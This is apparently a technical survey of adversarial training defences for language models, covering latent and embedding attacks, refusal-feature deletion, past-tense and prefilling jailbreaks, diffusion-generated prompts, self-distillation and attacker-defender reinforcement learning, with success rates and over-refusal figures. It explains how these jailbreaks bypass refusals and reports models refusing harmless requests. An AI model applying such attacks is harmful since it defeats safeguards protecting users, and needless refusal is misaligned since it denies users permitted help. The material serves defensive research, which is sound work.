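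A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Its loss is $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$, where $h$ is how much more the model under attack prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. The loss penalizes overshooting the target of $1/2\beta$ as much as falling short of it, which helps keep the model from refusing everything. None of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. On Mistral, CAPO cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5%, but the model then answered only about 64% of the harmless requests.

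To check whether the attacks caused the gains, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without the attacks and found no improvement in robustness. Replacing the ten attack steps with a single large one gave similar robustness but slightly less useful models. One-step attacks worked better here than they did for Mądry and colleagues with images, although Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with word attacks rather than a stronger version of the training attack.

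They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's weakness to embedding attacks and its weakness to GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG in evaluations. The evidence is weak because all the models were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four of them.

The saving in computation is much better established. Making one training attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Ten of the 20 run forward to compute the model's output, and ten run backward to compute gradients. One weight update on Mistral took 3.2 seconds on an A100 chip, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT.

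### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation deeper in the model, to the residual stream at a middle layer. The residual stream is the running total of activations for each token, which each layer reads and adds its results to. Proponents argue that middle-layer activations represent concepts more abstractly than embeddings do, so one small change to them can imitate the effect of many different prompts.

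Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted form. They wanted to protect a model from failures for which developers have no examples, including kinds of attack held out of training. The perturbation only has to make the model worse at giving the desired answer. If $h$ is the activations, $y$ the desired answer and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change, the attack looks for

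$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\log p_\theta(y \mid h+\delta)$$

For a harmful request, such an attack can succeed by making the model write nonsense. The weight update then trains the model to resist a kind of damage that no attacker wants. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the attack a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ to aim for:

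$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid h+\delta)$$

In the researchers' jailbreak experiments, the attack also lowered the probability of a refusal. It changed activations at four layers spread through the network, but only at the request's tokens, because the attack and the weight update are optimised for different answers. One language model wrote the harmful requests, and two others supplied a harmful answer and a refusal for each. To protect ordinary behaviour, the researchers either mixed normal conversations into the training or penalised changes in the model's predictions on them. The penalty generally worked better.

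Targeted latent training was tested only in combination with refusal training and embedding attacks, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Llama 3, the combination cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%, and that of prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training alone cut GCG's rate to 3.9% and prefilling's to 13.5%, but raised PAIR's to 14.3%. The Llama 3 experiment didn't test embedding attacks without latent ones, so it can't show how much the deeper perturbations added. After the combined training, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

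An untargeted version gave similar or slightly worse robustness against most attacks and much worse robustness against GCG and prefilling, but it harmed general performance less. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that targeted training helped remove backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

The figures above come from StrongREJECT, a grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54% under HarmBench's classifier, compared with 8.9% under StrongREJECT, though the ranking of the defences stayed much the same.

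On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure while using over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The pass count ignores that a chip can process many of R2D2's candidate strings at once, so GPU hours are a better guide to what a developer would save. This suggests that other pass counts in this field also overstate the practical difference.

### Refusal-feature adversarial training

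CAT and latent training still have to search for each perturbation, even if only for a few steps. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with a calculation based on how models recognise harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. To find it at layer $l$, one averages the activations at the end of many harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

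$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

This difference is the refusal feature. Deleting it from a request means removing the part of the request's activations that lies along $r^{(l)}$. For example, if the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal feature pointed along the first axis, deletion would leave (0, 4). After deletion, the model has much less information indicating that the request is harmful.

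Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary jailbreaks work in much the same way. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. To test whether this shift caused the jailbreaks to succeed, they took ones that had worked and reset the feature to its value for the original requests, which made nearly all of them fail.

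They also claim that deleting the feature approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. They compared the feature with 99 random directions and found that the version from the last few layers did about the most damage. This comparison is weak support for the claim. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that random noise does little harm to image classifiers either, so a direction can do more damage than 99 random ones and still be far from the worst.

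ReFAT deletes the feature from the model's internal numbers for some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognise them by other signs. The feature changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. To keep the model useful, ReFAT also trains it on helpful answers to harmless requests, including 150 examples from XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous. ReFAT deletes the feature only during training.

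Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and ran the attacks on 400 requests at HarmBench's default settings. Their Llama 3 results compare most of the methods. Each success rate is an average over three judge models.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) | Deleting the refusal feature (%) | Safe XSTest requests answered (%) | Passes per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
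| None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 | – |
| Refusals only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 2 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,572 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 22 |
| Targeted latent training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

ReFAT's biggest lead is against deletion of the refusal feature, which is the attack it trains on. CAT and latent training both did better than ReFAT against GCG. ReFAT was clearly the best against PAIR, which is a harder test of whether the training carries over to other attacks, because PAIR rewrites requests in ordinary language. ReFAT also did well on the other two models, cutting PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8% on Mistral and from 38.4% to 8.8% on Gemma. The latent training results come from the finished model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so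 differences in training data may explain part of them.

Yu and colleagues say ReFAT uses 1,700 times less compute than R2D2. That ratio is based only on forward passes. With backward passes included, it is about 1,030.

Some GCG strings still jailbroke the ReFAT model by making it answer in Italian or heavy slang. This may be because the harmless requests used to calculate the refusal feature were in standard English. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the feature from more varied language.

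### MixAT and circuit breakers

MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines word-level attacks with continuous attacks on the model's internal numbers during training. The model therefore learns from wordings that a person could send, as well as from perturbations that match no wording.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also change how a model represents harmful requests, but they aren't adversarial training because they involve no search for attacks. Yu and colleagues describe the aim as short-circuiting the internal process a model uses to gather information for an unsafe answer.

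A related method for removing dangerous knowledge shows how one can retrain representations without an attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues used it in another of their experiments under the name RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \| h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha \, \| h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \|^2$$

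The first part pulls the model's activations on dangerous text towards $c\,u$, a fixed random direction $u$ scaled by a constant $c$, so that later layers get little usable information. The second part keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The method doesn't search for a worst case, which makes training simpler but means the new representations are never tested against an attack during training. When Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to RMU, the model scored lower on questions about dangerous biology and computer security, and lost 1 to 2 percentage points in general ability.

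### Attacks without a fixed target

The methods above, except for untargeted latent training, give the attack a fixed target, either a particular harmful answer or the removal of one direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training attacks too uniform. Real jailbreaks can lead a model to give harmful help as code, in role-play or in another language, but an attack aimed at "Sure, here is how" mostly produces plain compliance. A model trained against such attacks may fail when the harmful answer takes another form.

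Their alternative learns 64 perturbations together. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10 and measures how much it shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful requests. The assumption is that layer 10 mostly represents the meaning of the request, while layer 20 is closer to the decision about how to respond. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

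$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \; \| C(v_1,\dots,v_{64}) \|_* \qquad \text{with } \|v_k\| = 1$$

The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are longer and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The search therefore favours strong perturbations with different effects, and it doesn't require anyone to write harmful answers. The outer loop trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations and to answer harmless requests much as it did before.

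In a ten-step example, the share of answers that were harmful rose from 17% to 67%. Chen and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning and calculated their entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Average entropy among harmful answers rose from 0.07 to 0.70, so the attacks became more varied, but this is still modest variety for 64 perturbations.

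Chen and colleagues compared their method with four others on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using seven kinds of attack. They report average StrongREJECT scores, which aren't success rates because they also reflect how useful a harmful answer is. The clearest difference was on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama 3, it scored 22.3 against the original model, 19.2 after targeted latent training, 18.7 after ReFAT and 8.3 after the new method. The gap was much smaller on requests in other languages, where the score fell from 10.0 to 4.2 and 4.6 with the two older methods and to 3.5 with the new one.

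All the methods made Llama 3 refuse more harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 10.0%. Targeted latent training raised this to 38.4%, ReFAT to 29.9% and the new method to 19.5%. The increases for the two older methods were much larger than on XSTest. The new method's training data included 1,000 other requests from OR-Bench, which may have helped it on this test. On Mistral, ReFAT led to slightly fewer refusals than the new method.

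To test whether variety explains the gains, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5: one with no latent attack, one with a single targeted perturbation, one with 512 learned perturbations, and one with only the 64 most dissimilar of those. The last two versions were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the one trained with a single targeted perturbation. They conclude that variety matters more than number. The experiment shows that the extra 448 perturbations added little, but it didn't include a version trained with 64 similar perturbations. Some of the advantage over the single perturbation could therefore come from using more perturbations or from dropping the fixed target.

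The method needs about 0.012 seconds per perturbation, compared with 0.85 for targeted latent training and 0.24 for ReFAT. The time per perturbation is low because the method builds all 64 at once, which takes roughly 0.8 seconds in total and about 64 times as much memory for activations during the search. Chen and colleagues don't compare the computation required with R2D2's. They also note that their perturbations, like those of earlier methods, only add a fixed vector to the activations, whereas real jailbreaks probably change them in more complicated ways.

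## Covering phrasings and answer openings that training missed

In 2024, many leading models that refused a harmful request would answer it if the user put it in the past tense. For example, instead of asking how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, the user would ask how burglars did it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests 20 times each. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one rewrite for 88% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original wording. With only one rewrite per request, the rate was 57%.

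Adversarial training against a different attack didn't help. R2D2, which is trained on GCG strings, had the highest past-tense success rate of the eight models in the main comparison, at 98%. Developers seem to fix the attacks they know about. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GCG strings built against another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The success rate of past-tense rewrites rose from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% on GPT-4o.

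The gap was easy to close once it was found. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success, 20 tries (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
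|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests on topics outside its training set, but it also refused many more harmless requests. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) reports the same trade-off in other models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on a mix with 30% refusals cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 51% to 0%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on a hard set of safe OR-Bench requests from 12.9% to 98.5%.

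Their own, more targeted repair starts by finding attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that play a role only when the past-tense attack succeeds. They rescale the output of these heads while fine-tuning the model to refuse, so that it has to learn to refuse by other routes, and then remove the rescaling. This reduced Qwen's past-tense success rate to 8%, but the model also refused 70.5% of the safe requests, more than five times as many as before.

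### Weak search and narrow coverage

A model can remain vulnerable after adversarial training for two reasons. The inner loop may search too weakly around each training request and miss the most effective disguise for it. The training set may also contain too few kinds of request, so the search never starts near the wording an attacker later uses. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods strengthened the search but neglected the variety of requests.

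The past-tense result shows why a better search around each training request can't replace training on more phrasings. A continuous attack shifts the embeddings of the tokens already in a request. The past-tense version has different tokens, and often a different number of them, so even a very thorough search around the original request may do nothing to prepare the model for the past-tense version.

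Hu and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of jailbreak. A GCG string exploits the quirks of one model and often fails on others. What they call data-specific prompts would naturally come before a harmful answer in ordinary text, and these tend to work on many models because the models have trained on much of the same text. Hu and colleagues want training to cover data-specific prompts.

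### Distributional Adversarial Training

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), finds such prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also take a fixed answer and propose a prompt that would lead to it. DAT has four steps:

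1. The researchers take 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, each with an answer that agrees to help.
2. A diffusion model called LLaDA proposes 1,000 prompts that fit each answer.
3. The model that needs protection responds to every prompt, and a StrongREJECT judge scores the responses. The researchers keep the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in total.
4. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) then runs on these prompts.

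In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y) \Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $y$ is a harmful answer, $x$ is a prompt that the diffusion model generates for it, and $\delta$ is the change to the prompt's embeddings. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is high when the model is more likely to give the harmful answer than a refusal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The main change from CAT is that $x$ comes from a diffusion model instead of a fixed list.

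Hu and colleagues prove a limit on the error from using the diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones. The average worst-case loss on the diffusion prompts differs from the average on real prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value the worst-case loss can take and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer and the real prompts for it. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $M$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the difference is at most 1.

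The proof assumes that the loss has a limit and that the harmful answers are typical of real ones, and the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Hu and colleagues didn't estimate $\varepsilon$. They also removed CAT's cut-offs on the loss because this improved robustness. They trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 rather than on a random sample. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect better diffusion models to help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the models they trained.

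The tests of DAT used 100 new behaviours and five attacks: GCG, PAIR with 20 tries, 1,024 new diffusion prompts, Best-of-N (1,000 randomly garbled versions of the request), and 1,000 sampled answers to the plain request. The table omits the success rates for GCG and the plain request, which were low for all the adversarially trained models except the one trained on diffusion prompts alone, against which GCG succeeded 20% of the time.

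| Model and training | PAIR (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Diffusion prompts (%) | At least one of the five attacks (%) | Safe XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none added | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Targeted latent training | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no continuous attack | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
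| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none added | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama, CAT stopped every garbled request but few diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without a continuous attack had the opposite effect. Only DAT, which combines diffusion prompts with a continuous attack, did well against both.

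DAT's lead over the older methods comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, and the same diffusion model wrote both the training and test prompts. This is good evidence that DAT carries over to new harmful topics, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new kinds of wording. The comparison included no past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the method.

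Two further experiments on Llama tested whether coverage explains the gain. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe XSTest requests that the model answered stayed at around 40%. They also trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At equal helpfulness, the model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of the diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for the other. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 least effective.

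DAT reduced the share of safe XSTest requests that the models answered, by about 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. CAT reduced it by the same amount for Llama but by less for Qwen. Hu and colleagues were able to tune DAT so that Llama answered nearly as many safe requests as the original model, but it then resisted diffusion prompts only about as well as it did with the earlier methods.

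The attack success rates in the table were also too low. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models with a stronger version of PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of behaviours for Qwen and 38% for Llama. With this version included, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 44% of behaviours for Qwen and 47% for Llama. DAT was still much more robust than targeted latent training, which failed on 96% of behaviours in the same tests.

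### Refusals only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Better coverage of prompts doesn't fix this weakness in how models learn to refuse.

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9. It then gives the whole answer with probability 0.45. Training can cut this to 0.0009 by lowering only the probability of starting, to 0.001. The model now looks safe, but anyone who can get it past the opening will still receive the harmful answer nine times out of ten.

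To see whether real models work this way, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They fed each pair the same harmful answers and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

They also showed that a refusal's opening words can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that starts like a refusal usually continues like one. Harmful opening words had the opposite effect on the chat model. It gave no harmful answers to the plain instructions, but the rate rose to 42.1% when its answers began with five tokens of a harmful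 answer, and to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with bomb instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little to correct.

To fill this gap, Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the chat model trained on the refusal alone. Otherwise, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to refuse even after starting to comply. Training also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers. The success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5% for attacks that supplied 40 harmful tokens, and from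 36.5% to 18.4% for GCG. In a test of general helpfulness, the share of the model's answers preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A model may still detect harm well into an answer, even as it continues writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. A linear classifier could identify the text as harmful from the model's activations at that marker, and the signal became clearer as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's own words were much less informative.

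*ShallowDefend* (2026), citing Qi and colleagues, still treats shallow alignment as the norm in current models. Its method keeps safety training concentrated near the start of the answer but replaces the stock refusal with an assessment of the request and an explicit decision that determines the rest of the answer.

### Adversarial Self-Distillation

In Qi and colleagues' method, the researchers choose the harmful openings in advance, but an attack may lead a model to write others. Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), which Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains on the openings the model itself writes under attack. It uses two copies of the model. The student receives the attacked request. The teacher receives the original request, which it normally refuses, and its weights stay fixed during each round. A round has four steps:

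1. Five kinds of automatic attack make about 228,000 attempts against the current model on 100 training behaviours. The researchers keep up to 16 successful prompts for each behaviour and attack.
2. The student answers prompts from this pool, and a judge picks out the harmful answers.
3. At every token of a harmful answer, the teacher reads the original request and the answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
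4. The weight update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The updated student becomes both student and teacher in the next round. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran five rounds on Qwen2.5 14B. They report results from the seventh round on Llama 3 8B, where they also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

The loss at each token is

$$\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

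where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "Sure, here is" and can either go on with the instructions or turn back. If the student gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 1.15. If the student moves to 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to 0.03. The student therefore learns how to get out of a harmful answer from the point it has reached.

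Training on a fixed refusal does not teach a model to turn back once it has started to comply. Two models can make identical predictions along the words of that refusal, and so have the same training loss, even if one always turns back after "Sure, here is" and the other never does. If the attacked prompt leads to that opening once in a thousand answers, their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. DAT also lowers the probability of one harmful reference answer, but the model could still comply in other ways.

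The proof behind this argument assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all of these predictions, so training on one opening also affects predictions after others. The proof therefore shows only that the training objective doesn't require recovery. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model recovers anyway.

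A second proof shows that the student's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected sum of the token losses over the rest of the answer. With $K = 0.02$, if the teacher eventually refuses 90% of the time, the student does so at least 80% of the time. The actual training loss only approximates $K$, and the bound doesn't help if the teacher fails to refuse.

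Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the models on the same 100 behaviours that Hu and colleagues used, but graded XSTest answers differently, so their XSTest figures aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Model and training | PAIR (%) | Diffusion prompts (%) | At least one of the five attacks (%) | Safe XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, none added | 92 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
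| DAT | 35 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
| ASD | 3 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| DAT, then two rounds of ASD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, none added | 70 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| DAT | 38 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
| ASD | 0 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

ASD clearly resisted these attacks better than DAT, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-distillation, because only ASD had trained on successful prompts from PAIR and GCG. The 8% for Llama is also optimistic, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose the seventh round for its low score on this test. The ninth and tenth rounds scored 14% and 16%. Each result comes from a single training run.

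To test recovery directly, they made the models continue from the start of a harmful answer. After eight such tokens, the DAT version of Qwen no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text, such as one word repeated. The ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases. On Llama, both versions complied 9% of the time, but DAT refused outright in 16% of cases and ASD in 6%. The recovery advantage that motivated ASD therefore appeared only on Qwen.

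ASD did avoid teaching Qwen to repeat one stock refusal. In 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, the DAT version gave the same reply 99.66% of the time, while nearly all of the ASD version's answers differed from one another.

Over-refusal remains the main drawback. Without the penalty for drifting on harmless prompts, Llama answered none of the safe XSTest requests after one round of ASD. With the penalty, it answered 75.6%, but at least one attack still worked for 98% of behaviours. More rounds made the model harder to attack but less helpful.

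On Qwen, the final ASD model refused 68% of harmless requests containing words with a second, dangerous meaning, compared with 8% for the original model and 20% for DAT. When asked how to kill a Python process, it called the request inappropriate but then gave the commands. The increase in refusals was smaller for Llama, which was about as helpful after ASD as after DAT. This may be partly because half of the harmless prompts in Llama's training resembled harmful requests, while Qwen's were all ordinary conversation.

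## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

Adversarial Self-Distillation searches for new prompts in every round, but the five attack methods it uses never improve. Once a model has learned to handle the kinds of prompt those methods produce, it gains little from further rounds. Since 2025, several groups have instead used reinforcement learning to train the attacker alongside the defender, so the attacks change as the defender improves.

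*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed collection of attacks stops being useful for training. Developers already reward models for resisting attacks written by people, other models or real users, but these collections are small, and a model quickly overfits to the patterns in them. For example, if every malicious email in the training set sounds urgent, the model can score perfectly by ignoring urgent emails, but a calm malicious email will still succeed.

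An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has a reason to try the calm email. Its reward depends on whether the attack works against the current defender, so a style that has stopped working earns nothing. Many of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes $G$ attacks with the same goal, each gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

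$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The update makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose two of eight attacks succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. Then $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and $s$ is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

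The defender can learn in the same way, by comparing several of its answers to one attack. If it refuses in all eight answers, the rewards are identical and it learns nothing from the update. A weak attacker is therefore of little use for training the defender.

### Self-RedTeam and MAGIC

Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites harmful requests as attacks, then answers them, and whatever one role gains the other loses. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that training one model for both roles pulls the same weights in opposite directions, so their method, MAGIC, uses two separate models.

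An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to disguise a request. They then trained the two models in turn, keeping one frozen while the other learned. The attacker rewrote 15,000 harmful requests and 15,000 harmless ones for the defender. The defender lost reward for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

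Wen and colleagues also prove that at the game's equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof assumes that a safe fallback, such as a refusal, is always available and never scores below zero. At equilibrium the defender gives a highest-scoring answer to every prompt, so it never gives an unsafe one, which by definition scores below zero. The proof doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that computing it exactly is generally intractable for a language model.

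The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns of attack success rates are for collections of adversarial prompts. DAN consists of role-play jailbreaks written by people.

| Training | WildGuardTest (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | PAIR (%) | Safe XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36.5 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 94.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 25.5 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 31.9 | 90.4 |
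| MAGIC | 2.3 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 94.5 |

The judge model Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training and also graded the first three columns, which favours MAGIC. GPT-4o graded the PAIR tests, where MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was much smaller. The strongest attack in that series, AutoDAN-Turbo, still succeeded 54.7% of the time against MAGIC, down from 75% for the original model. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies succeeded against the MAGIC model on 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

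Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen attacker. On WildJailbreak, attacks on this defender succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full version. But it answered only 81.2% of safe XSTest requests, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 33.7% to 23.5%, while the full version stayed at 33.2%. On these benchmarks, training the attacker as well kept the defender useful but didn't make it harder to attack.

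### Attackers that settle on one style

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study at Microsoft with a method called AdvGRPO. They first trained the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, then paired it with a Qwen2.5 7B defender and switched between training the two models every ten updates. Half of the defender's training requests were harmless, and it earned rewards for giving relevant, detailed answers to them.

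Removing a model's refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 14% of HarmBench requests in a single message, while Qwen2.5 7B got them on 29% before attack training and 69.5% after it. Stronger attackers also seemed to produce stronger defenders. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 85.9% of the time against the original defender, 31.7% after it was trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2% after it was trained with a 14-billion-parameter one. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

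The original model's 85.9% is well above the 70.1% that Wen and colleagues measured for the same model on the same benchmark. The two groups used different judges, so the published scores for MAGIC and AdvGRPO aren't comparable. In the Microsoft comparison, the most robust defender came from AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two models on preferences between answers. It cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 8.5% but answered only 81.2% of safe XSTest requests. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker answered 93.6%, close to the original model's 95.6%.

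AdvGRPO did worst on unfamiliar styles of attack. DAN prompts still worked 24% of the time, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because the attacking model had come to present nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. GRPO encourages this repetition because it rewards whichever framing works most reliably and doesn't reward finding a different one.

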